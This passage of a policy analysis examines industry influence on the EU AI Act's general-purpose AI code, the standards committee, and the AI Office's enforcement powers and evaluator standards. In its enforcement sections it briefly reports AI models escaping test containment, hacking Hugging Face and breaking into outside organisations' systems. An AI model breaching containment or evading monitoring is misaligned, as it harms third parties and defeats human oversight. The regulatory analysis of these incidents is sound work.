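The requirement for external evaluation survived opposition from companies. A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the technology industry had pushed back against it, though much less than against the copyright rules. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies founded, welcomed the requirement in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* but wanted more detail, including legal protection for evaluators. The requirement has exceptions that could become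 important, but the campaign groups' investigation does not trace them to a company's request.

Google and Microsoft got the change they wanted to the list of risks, at least at first. The second draft had separated systemic risks, which developers must assess, from "additional risks for consideration". Both companies sent papers to EU governments arguing, in identical wording, that large-scale illegal discrimination belonged in the second group. The chairs moved it there in the third draft, so developers would have to examine it only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission to express "great concern".

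The final code partly reversed this. Partnership on AI noted that the drafters had responded to criticism by covering a wider range of risks, including risks to fundamental rights. But discrimination is still not one of the four compulsory risks, so a developer can consider it and conclude that no further action is needed.

(The identical wording is good evidence that the two papers had a common source. It may have been direct coordination or a text from a trade association, and it doesn't show that the papers caused the change, because the chairs also had 336 submissions to read.)

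On public disclosure, the result suits companies, but the evidence of lobbying is weaker. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) took part in three of the working groups and objected that the third draft "dramatically limits" transparency by requiring developers to publish little more than contact details. Under the final code, developers give the AI Office far more information than they give the public, and are only encouraged to consider what else they could publish about their models. Developers had an obvious interest in limiting public disclosure, but secrecy about dangerous capabilities can also protect the public.

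The changes that most clearly match industry requests concern copyright, where the rules don't depend on measuring danger. The earlier drafts would have required developers to check the copyright status of datasets they got from others. Google and Microsoft objected that this would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft instead required developers to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". It also replaced a ban on uses that infringe copyright with a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of such uses.

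### Developers who resisted and a lawyer who objected

Resistance from Meta and Google suggests that industry did not simply write the code. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper and announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. Google also cast doubt on its participation but eventually signed.

This is evidence against complete capture, but companies can also threaten not to sign as a way to bargain. Nemitz and Oueslati argue that some people in the EU had come to measure the code's success by the number of large companies that signed it, which gave every reluctant company leverage. A civil-society participant similarly told the campaign groups that the drafters had to give the companies enough to get them to sign.

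Developers also have different interests. The code's risk framework resembles policies that OpenAI and Anthropic already had, so it was probably easier for them to accept than for a company without such a policy. Both the signatures and the refusals are consistent with some companies having captured the code to the disadvantage of others.

Martin Ebers raised a different objection in Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), published in April, when the third draft was under discussion. The code's only purpose was to clarify duties in the Act, Ebers argued, and the drafters were adding new ones. The chief example was the commitment to obtain external risk assessments before release, since the Act requires adversarial testing but does not say that outsiders must do it. (A recital mentions independent external testing as one possibility, so the drafters didn't invent the idea,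 but they did make an option into a commitment.)

Ebers also thought that some of the third draft's copyright measures went beyond EU law, even though the campaign groups considered the copyright chapter badly weakened. Both criticisms can be correct, because the campaign groups compared the third draft with the second, while Ebers compared it with the Act.

The procedure worried Ebers as well. An EU regulation governs how harmonised standards are made, with rights of participation and formal objections, but the Act's rules for drafting the code do little more than let the AI Office invite people to help. Academics, many without legal training, were leading the work at great speed. Weak procedures make it harder to rule out that industry controlled the drafting, though they don't show that it did.

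The legal part of the objection is now much weaker. Ebers assumed that the Commission would approve the code through a binding act and that compliance would bring a presumption of conformity. Neither happened, and the EU's amendments of summer 2026 ruled both out. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, adds that the final code describes itself as guidance that creates no new obligations.

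Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, made the opposite complaint about energy use, arguing that the code excuses developers from reporting some energy data that the Act requires them to keep (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application*). The Commission replied that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate. In early 2026 the European Ombudsman asked it to justify that position (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If Lagodinsky is right, the code's energy provisions fall short of the law itself, which is a firmer baseline for judging them than an earlier draft.

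### Who sits on the standards committee

Harmonised standards are supposed to replace the code eventually, and the committee that would probably write them has its own problem with industry influence. That committee is JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, which is writing the standards for high-risk systems. It doesn't publish its members' names, so Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee or whom others described as members, and added a few from conference pages and similar sources.

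Of the 143 people identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. The remaining 29 presumably include officials and staff of standards bodies.

The count is rough. The Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the researchers found at most about 70% of the members, and they couldn't confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one. They saw no reason to suspect bias, but a consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a committee seat.

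In January 2025, the European Commission acknowledged to the campaign group that industry still made up the majority of the committee. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a later survey of the committee in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many members answered.

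Much of the disagreement may be about how to classify consultants. If the 24 in the campaign group's sample counted as independents, corporations would account for only 38% of the members. Whether they should count as independent depends on who pays them, which consultants on the committee don't have to declare publicly.

Some national committees publish their membership, which gives better evidence. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part in the European work, over half of the 89 members came from industry and two came from civil society. These committees matter because national bodies vote on European standards. A company with offices in several countries can join several committees. One expert told the researchers that people from seven countries had voiced very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line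 manager.

Big companies don't always win there, however. According to an expert on the committee, American technology firms pushed for an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited it. The Commission rejected it because it mainly addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. The committee wrote a separate European standard instead, after a dispute that delayed the work by more than a year.

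The Commission has not requested standards for foundation models, so none of this directly concerns them. But moving from the code to standards could increase industry's influence. Academics with no financial interests in the industry wrote the code. The researchers found an editor's name for seven of the international AI standards that the committee was drawing on, and six of those editors represented companies.

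### What the Ombudsman found

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working papers, and ensure a better balance of interests.

Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. The Commission had told the campaign group that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she found this hard to reconcile with recent judgments of the EU's Court of Justice, which has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

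In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process. Seven of its officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, and about a dozen reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025. But it said it held no documents showing whom the experts worked for. It refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because it said doing so would exclude AI companies and their knowledge. It also argued that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards.

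The first reason is stronger than the second. A ban on conflicts of interest would exclude most of the people who have built such systems. But the campaign group had also asked for disclosure, which wouldn't exclude anyone, and a list of employers seems unlikely to reduce sales of a standard.

In April 2026 Anjinho wrote, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the reply had clarified much but that important questions about transparency remained. She closed the case on 25 November. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve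 civil society more. She encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how.

The Ombudsman's decision is evidence against the claim that the Commission lets industry write the law. It doesn't settle whether industry has too much influence, because the Ombudsman examined the Commission's conduct rather than how lobbying affected each clause. The decision also concerned standards for high-risk systems, not the code for foundation models.

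### Which tests the evidence meets

The code meets the test of unequal access because developers had their own workshops, whose minutes others did not see. A few companies also reportedly saw a late version of the text that nobody else could read. The case is weaker but still fairly good for the standards committee, where membership is formally open but money, staff and offices in many countries give an advantage.

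Changes to the text on discrimination and copyright matched what companies had requested, but changes on external evaluation did not, and developers got exceptions there at most. The final text on public disclosure favours developers, but the evidence doesn't connect this to a particular request.

Whether the public lost protection depends on the baseline. The code lacks the second draft's compulsory check for large-scale discrimination, but it provides risk tiers, deadlines and outside testers that Article 55 alone does not. Energy data may be the only subject on which the code gives the public less than the Act. Even on the campaign groups' account, this would be weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, since few critics think the public would be better off with no code.

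The evidence does not meet the last test, because the chairs had a legal reason to move discrimination off the compulsory list. The Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and a small program that screens job applicants can also discriminate. The Commission, however, counts threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks.

Politics is another possible explanation. The Commission had made competitiveness a priority, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, promised that the code would impose no extra burden. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the American government's mission to the EU sent a letter opposing the code in April 2025. The campaign groups reply that technology companies had enlisted the Trump administration. If so, the letter was itself a way for industry to influence the code, but the groups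 infer this mostly from the companies' closeness to the administration.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that industry had privileged influence over the code. Weak capture on discrimination and copyright is plausible but unproven, and the evidence doesn't support the broader charge that industry captured the code as a whole. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reports that Virkkunen described the code as co-designed by AI stakeholders and "aligned with their needs", which does little to reassure anyone worried about the rest of the code.

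### Why poor measurement favours developers

Hardly anyone outside the industry can check a developer's claim that an external evaluation needs six months, or that a proposed threshold would catch harmless models. The developer has the unreleased model, its test results and the staff who know how to get the best performance from it. Bank supervisors have similarly depended on the firms they regulate when writing capital rules. By contrast, if a food company claims that a lead limit is impossible to meet, independent toxicologists can test its product in their own laboratories.

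Industry can have this influence without bad faith or even lobbying. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who worked on AI standards for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and an open call for contributions, so whoever already has a policy can shape the draft from the start. The code's drafters were in much the same position. The detailed methods that existed for managing catastrophic risk from AI were largely those that developers had written for themselves, so honest experts looking for the state of the art would have found them first.

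Poor measurement also makes capture harder to detect. Nobody can calculate how much risk a weaker clause adds, so neither critics nor companies can show whether the public lost anything. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) expect the problem to get worse with AI agents, systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They argue that developers' discretion and industry's part in standard-setting could weaken the limits on agents, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they would need to resist.

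The most useful remedy is probably a public body that tests models itself. Its staff could tell drafters from experience how long an evaluation takes and whether a proposed threshold makes sense. Wei and colleagues also recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society. The AI Office may run its own evaluations, and the UK's AI Security Institute already does. But both need developers' cooperation to test models before release, and their best staff can often earn much more at a developer.

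Publishing minutes would be cheaper. If a company tells drafters that a test is infeasible, others should be able to read and answer the claim before the text is final. Companies might speak less freely, and some details about dangerous capabilities would have to stay secret. The minutes could omit those details and still record who asked for each change. If a request came from a consultant, the minutes would also need to name the client.

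Funding lets other groups take part for long enough to have influence. By the European Commission's figures, the EU gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses in standard-setting. That covers standards of every kind, not just AI, and the four have no vote. But funded groups can still gain influence. The small-business group leads the working group on risk and quality management, and the trade unions' representative has chaired the task group on inclusiveness since it began. To influence the code, civil-society groups would have needed that support in the autumn of 2024, when the chairs were still deciding what the draft should cover.

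## Enforcing a duty when there is no agreed test

The AI Office can pursue a developer that evades its questions, even if nobody knows how dangerous the developer's models are. It would struggle much more against a developer that answered every question but misjudged the risk, because it would have to prove the misjudgement. In its first four months with enforcement powers, from August to early December 2026, it mostly asked questions.

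National regulators enforce many other parts of the Act, but the AI Office has sole authority over the rules on foundation models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so it cannot pass the harder cases to another authority.

### From a conversation to a fine

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has powers that range from talking to a developer to fining it or removing its model from the market. These powers differ in what the Commission must establish before using them and in how much the missing standards matter.

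| Power | What the Commission has to establish | Does it need an agreed measure of danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Nothing | No |
| Request for information | It needs the information to assess compliance | No |
| Access to a model for testing | Documents have not settled whether the developer complies, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | No, but it has to choose its own tests |
| Order to reduce a systemic risk | Its own evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" | Not formally, but the developer can dispute the tests |
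| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The order is necessary and appropriate | Probably, in most cases |
| Fine | The developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently | Not for refusals or missing steps, but usually for poor judgement |

The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it uses any of its formal powers. If the developer offers in that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and take no further action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle a case by promising to change their behaviour. Such a settlement suits a field without standards because both sides can agree on a specific step, such as an independent check of every test environment, without agreeing on how large the risk was.

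A request for information can cover the documents that the Act requires developers to keep and anything else "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Suppose a developer reports that it gave its model 500 hacking tasks, and the AI Office asks for the logs. If the developer doesn't reply, or the logs show only 300 tasks, the Commission can pursue a fine for ignoring a request or supplying incorrect information. The Commission would have to show intent or negligence, but not that 300 tasks were too few or that the model was dangerous.

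The maximum fine for misleading the AI Office is the same as for breaking the Act's main duties. European Commission's *Article 101* sets it at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, with the same maximum for refusing access to a model or ignoring an order. (Christoph gives a limit of 1% for failures over information and access, but the official text has no such limit.) If the maximum for these failures were much lower, a developer with something to hide might do better to withhold information. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion.

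Officials have broad power to test models. The European Commission's detailed rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let them ask for a model's source code, parameters and the infrastructure it runs on. They can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the officials did with the model, because a developer that knew their questions could train its next model to answer them well.

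The lack of standards matters most for orders to reduce a risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can order a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. The paragraph granting this power doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risk. To order a developer to reduce such a risk, the Commission must first evaluate the model and find grounds for serious concern. The developer could then challenge the evaluation with the usual objections to tests of AI models, for example that the score doesn't show what a real attacker could do.

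The same article sets no such condition for orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although these are harsher. The Commission only has to consider them necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably still expect strong reasons before letting officials take a product away from millions of users.

The Commission can act on less evidence when there is an urgent risk of serious damage. It can then order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the developer appears to have broken the law on a first look at the evidence. A developer that released a very capable model without any risk assessment could therefore face an interim order quickly. The Commission would still need to explain why the danger was urgent, which is difficult if nobody has tested the model.

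### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Two days later, Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, quoted a Commission spokesman as saying more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

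Fewer than thirty companies develop the riskiest models, so the AI Office seems to have written to ordinary providers as well. This fits Mätzler's account that providers with systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. Commissioner Virkkunen said the Office had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

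The requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports from a speech by Virkkunen that one question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. An official can judge many of the answers without an evaluation standard. For example, whether outsiders tested the model before release is a factual question, and the developer can say who they were and what access they had.

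The question about containment had become urgent over the summer. The agent that used two OpenAI models to hack Hugging Face had escaped from a test environment, and Anthropic's Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) recounts Euronews's finding that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents about the incidents, but that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies.

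On the same day, Virkkunen held a special meeting with the 60 experts of the Scientific Panel. They discussed the incidents and whether people can still monitor what models do. The panel then contributed its own questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessments and security. Since the panel contributed after 9 October, its questions probably belonged to a second round. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report that the Commission had requested more information, including about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

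Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources said that proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had announced neither proceedings nor a fine.

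Opening proceedings would give the Commission a formal route to a fine, but would not itself be a finding against either company. The Commission can already use its investigative powers without doing so. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it has to close the proceedings, but it can reopen them later, for instance if a company's information turns out to have been misleading.

### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

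The models caused the damage during testing, and the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the two cases as a test of whether the Act covers a model that escapes before its developer releases it.

Lawyers who think Article 55 doesn't cover unreleased models can point to the definition of a general-purpose model, which leaves out models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If an unreleased model isn't a general-purpose model, it can't be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 doesn't apply to it. The Act separately exempts research, testing and development before release. On this reading, a developer that let an unreleased model escape may have broken the laws on hacking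 or negligence, but not the AI Act.

Others think the duty to manage risk starts before release. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use, and the word "development" would add little if the duty began only at release. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The European Commission points out that the duty to notify can start while a developer is still building a model, so the Act also applies to some unreleased models.

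Kwon and Casper read one of the exemptions as covering only systems that a company develops and deploys for the sole purpose of scientific research and development. A company that plans to sell a model has another purpose from the start, so it could hardly rely on that exemption. But their argument doesn't overcome the definition, which excludes models in development whatever the company plans to do with them.

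The Act's exemption for testing does not cover tests in real-world conditions. An accidental escape does not fit this exclusion well, because the Act uses the phrase "real-world conditions" for planned trials outside the laboratory and the developers meant to run closed tests, though the models did attack real organisations.

The literal text favours the developers if the model had never been on the market. It helps them much less if customers could already use the model being tested, since the definition excludes models only before release. The Commission could also focus on the company instead of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models with systemic risk, and they presumably use many of the same staff and procedures to contain released and unreleased ones. If a containment procedure failed in July, the AI Office has good reason to ask whether it is adequate for the models on sale.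 No court has yet ruled on any of this.

The dispute over the exemption matters more when the AI Office wants to fine a provider than when it asks for information. The Office may request whatever it needs to assess a provider's compliance, and information about an escape is relevant to how the provider secures all its models. A company that refused to answer would be relying on a court to accept its reading of the exemption.

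One sensible reason to exempt research is that developers have to provoke dangerous behaviour to study it, and a company that risked a fine for every bad result might test less or write less down. But that reason doesn't require exempting harm to outsiders. Some other industries are regulated before their products reach customers. Kwon and Casper note that American nuclear regulators have inspectors on site with live access to data, and that drug companies must submit detailed protocols before and during trials.

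Research is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use inside an AI company. A company may experiment on a model and use it to write software on the same day. While writing software, the model may have access to the company's servers and fewer safeguards than the public version. If the exemption covered both uses, the company could use its most powerful models for years without the Act's main safety duties applying to them.

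### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive

The side with the burden of proof loses if neither side can prove its case. With settled science, it often makes little difference who has the burden, because a laboratory test will usually give the same result whoever pays for it. With AI models, inconclusive evidence is normal, so the rule about who must prove what can matter more than the evidence.

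The same test result can lead to release or to a ban, depending on whether the authority or the developer has the burden of proof. If a model completes 300 independent trials without a failure, an authority that has to show the model is unreliable will lose, because it has no failure to point to. A developer that has to show a failure rate below one in a million will also lose, because 300 clean trials rule out only rates above about 1%.

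Or suppose that the evidence leaves a 20% chance that a model's risk is unacceptable. An authority that must show that the risk is probably unacceptable needs more than 50%, so it can't act. If the developer must show with 95% confidence that the risk is acceptable, the chance has to be below 5%, so it can't release the model. Any figure between 5% and 50% gives opposite results under the two rules. (EU law sets neither percentage for such cases.)

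At present, the Commission has to prove its case. It can fine a developer only if it finds that the developer broke the law intentionally or negligently. It must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step in an investigation restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court. The Commission can therefore wait for better science in a difficult case, though by then the model will be long out of date.

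Developers also carry part of the burden, because they must justify their risk assessments and any claim to be exempt from the extra duties. But giving reasons is much easier than convincing a sceptical official that those reasons are right. A developer who gives a coherent explanation will prevail over an official who merely doubts it.

Negligence makes the Commission's task somewhat easier, because officials can compare what a developer did with what a careful developer would have done. That comparison is simplest for ordinary engineering. In the summer's incidents, officials could ask whether anyone had checked that the test environment was cut off from the internet, who was watching the logs and how long the company took to notice. They could answer these questions without estimating how likely the model was to cause a catastrophe. Unless the research exemption prevents it, containment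 is a far better subject for a first case than a disputed danger threshold.

#### The case for making developers prove safety

Developers know far more about their models than anyone else, and according to Kwon and Casper, outsiders learn about internal models only when companies choose to disclose information. If outsiders have to prove that a model is dangerous, companies have a reason to test less, because the results could be used as evidence against them. Requiring companies to prove safety would instead give them a reason to pay for better tests, and the science might improve faster.

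Releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one also do different amounts of harm. Let *q* be the chance that a model is unacceptably dangerous, and suppose that the first mistake does *k* times as much harm as the second. Holding the model back is better on average if *q* × *k* > 1 − *q*, or equivalently if *q* > 1/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful and 1% if a wrong release is 99 times as harmful. An authority that couldn't act until danger was more likely than not would therefore act far too late on a model that might help to cause mass deaths.

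#### The case against

Nobody can say what would count as proof that a model is safe. Ruling out rare failures takes millions of trials without a failure, and even those would not cover uses missing from the test. Strictly requiring proof would therefore amount to a ban on new models. Officials would have to accept weaker evidence and decide case by case how much was enough. Companies with large legal departments would probably cope with this better than small ones.

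The rule could also make weak tests look stronger than they are. Developers that needed proof of safety would look for tests their models could pass, and officials under pressure to decide would be tempted to accept them. The public might then trust an official approval that rested on little more than a good benchmark score. Holding back useful models also has drawbacks, for example if hospitals or security teams have to wait for better tools.

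The calculation with *q* and *k* explains why society might want to act on a small chance of disaster, but it doesn't remove these difficulties. Nobody can measure *q* for a particular model, and people disagree about *k*. The calculation also supports a stricter rule only for models that could plausibly cause enormous harm. For other models, a wrong delay may be about as bad as a wrong release.

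A narrower change would avoid much of the problem. The developer could be required to prove facts that it was able to record, while the Commission would have to prove how dangerous the model is. If a developer had no log showing that its test environment was sealed, officials would assume it was open. If it couldn't produce the transcripts of a test, they would assume the test wasn't done. Developers could comply by keeping good records, and nobody would have to settle the science first. Like the present law, the rule wouldn't catch a company with perfect records and bad judgement.

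### How many people the AI Office has

A regulator that has to prove its case needs people who can read test logs, run models and answer a company's experts. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the new enforcement work, which would increase the staff by about a quarter, but they depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

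The first round of requests alone went to about as many companies as the compliance team has members. Each reply may include technical reports, logs and legal arguments, and the team has other tasks. The AI Office also enforces the rules on AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot from a company that trains its own models, and on systems built into the largest online platforms.

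Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise foundation models by 2030. The compliance and safety teams together have 72 staff, some of whom may not supervise models. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so its figure may be too high, but Christoph also describes the unit for the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller.

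The AI Office has some outside help. Members of the Scientific Panel, mostly academics, can advise it and carry out evaluations. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises on testing and evaluation. The European Commission has also opened channels for complaints from companies that build on foundation models and for whistleblowers at the developers. A tip from an employee can save months of investigation because officials then know which document to ask for.

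Requests for information are especially attractive to the AI Office because it has few staff and no agreed test. Writing a question takes much less work than answering it, and the answer commits the developer to a version of events, though somebody still has to check it. In an open letter in November, campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament complained that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk's summary, they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results.

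### Using the powers early or talking first

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, wants the AI Office to use its powers early. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years". She wants the AI Office to focus its limited staff on the few companies with the most capable models and to begin with areas such as cyber risk. She argues that it shouldn't wait for a major incident, because some dangers, such as biological weapons, may give no visible warning.

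Delaying enforcement is also harmful in a field without standards, because the law judges developers partly by the state of the art, and a compliance gap that nobody challenges can become normal practice. For example, if one developer skips outside testing in 2026 without consequences, its competitors have a reason to skip it in 2027. Christoph similarly recommends early requests to every signatory of the European code, to reveal gaps "before those gaps harden into accepted practice".

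The Commission prefers to start with dialogue and use its formal powers where dialogue isn't enough. It says its talks with developers since 2025 have helped them improve how they assess and reduce risks. Such talks can also teach officials how the companies test their models, which they need to know to ask good questions. A company may also admit a weakness more readily in a meeting than in a document that could lead to a fine.

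The Commission also has a legal reason to be patient. If it fined a developer for an inadequate risk assessment and lost in court because it couldn't say what an adequate one looked like, every other developer would cite the judgment. It would be safer to begin with a few well-documented cases about refusals, false statements or missing tests. But outsiders can't see what dialogue achieves. The Commission hasn't shown which practices changed because of its talks, and it needed formal requests to get satisfactory information about the summer's incidents.

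The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that the choice is less stark than it sounds. Its duties for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they still changed how seriously platforms took the law. The AI Office has also started quickly so far, sending requests after three weeks, although it has fewer staff and less settled rules.

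Pressure from the United States makes both approaches harder. After the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". OpenAI and Anthropic are both American, so a fine against either could lead to trade retaliation. But if the Commission keeps talking, critics can accuse it of giving in to Washington, and developers may conclude that the threat works. Writing to more than 30 companies on three continents at least makes it harder to claim that the AI Office has singled out American ones.

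The pressure may have eased a little in November, when the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres. According to Uuk, the Financial Times reported that EU leaders hoped this would make a global agreement on AI more likely. But Trump is still president and can respond to a fine with tariffs.

Touzet's six months end on 2 February 2027. If the Commission opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, it will have acted within that period, though any fine would probably come much later.

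## Writing evaluation standards while the rules already apply

A legal duty to test can help bring about the measurement that the law lacks, because it creates demand for testers and forces somebody to decide what a good test is. Probably the clearest example is the European code's requirement for qualified, independent external evaluators. Between June and October 2026, the AI Office asked experts what those words should mean, proposed a way to score evaluators and published its response to the experts' comments. But the result isn't binding, and the largest improvement in outsiders' access to models that year came from promises that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September.

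### Scoring the evaluators

The code already gives examples of who is qualified, but "independent" is harder to define. A developer might hire a firm that earns half its income from that developer, or one whose founder used to work there and still owns shares.

The AI Office started on 12 June with the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), which sought people who had tested these models or written influential work on testing them. It selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended an online workshop on 15 July, where the AI Office presented its proposal. It published a report on 21 October.

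The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* aims for a system that scores evaluators on their qualifications and independence. A qualified evaluator needs knowledge of the subject and skill in evaluation. A virologist may know which questions about a pathogen are dangerous but not how to get a model's best performance, while a software engineer may know how to get that performance but not which questions are dangerous. An independent evaluator is free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. A developer's executive on the evaluator's board would presumably count as managerial influence, and reliance on the developer's staff to run the tests as operational influence.

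The experts broadly welcomed the proposal but raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and how to score financial and managerial independence. The AI Office responded at the workshop and in the report, and described its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

A system that rates evaluators on skill and independence can reach different results depending on how it combines the scores. Suppose a specialist firm gets 9 out of 10 for skill and 3 for independence, and a university group gets 3 and 9. A system that adds the scores would treat them as equal, with 12 each, while one that requires at least 5 on each quality would reject both. Adding is riskier, because a skilled evaluator that depends on the developer can produce a convincing report that leaves out the worst findings.

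Strict minimums also have a drawback, because each criterion that shrinks the pool of evaluators makes a developer more likely to find no suitable one and proceed without outside tests, as the code allows in that case. A graded score would let the AI Office accept a weaker evaluator and give its results less weight, which seems better than no outside test.

The requirements concern evaluators that developers choose. The AI Office excluded from the workshop the Scientific Panel and the experts whom the Commission may appoint for its own tests. It also linked the use of external evaluators to the Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators, so this link could matter for a developer that hasn't signed the code. The AI Office could argue that the developer's risk assessment is inadequate if no qualified external evaluator took part, though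 the developer could reply that a workshop report can't add a duty to the Act.

Legal analysis can also turn a vague duty into a usable criterion. The European Commission published a report on 28 October about the code's commitment on who manages risk inside a company. It starts from the commitment's wording, purpose and surrounding law, and compares the commitment with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It separates four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. This method works for assigning responsibilities within a company because other industries have done that for decades. It would help less with a test for loss of control, because there is little existing practice to draw on.

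### Evaluators inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models by sending prompts and reading the answers, as a customer would. In an April comment on the Commission's draft enforcement rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) noted that outside evaluators typically can't examine a model's parameters or internal activity. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, works for an extended period with employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

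The case for embedding evaluators became stronger after the Hugging Face hack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version shortly before release could not have caught a problem that arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, adds that some of the worst risks come from a company's use of its own models. Many also depend on procedures that a tester who sees only the finished model can't check, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

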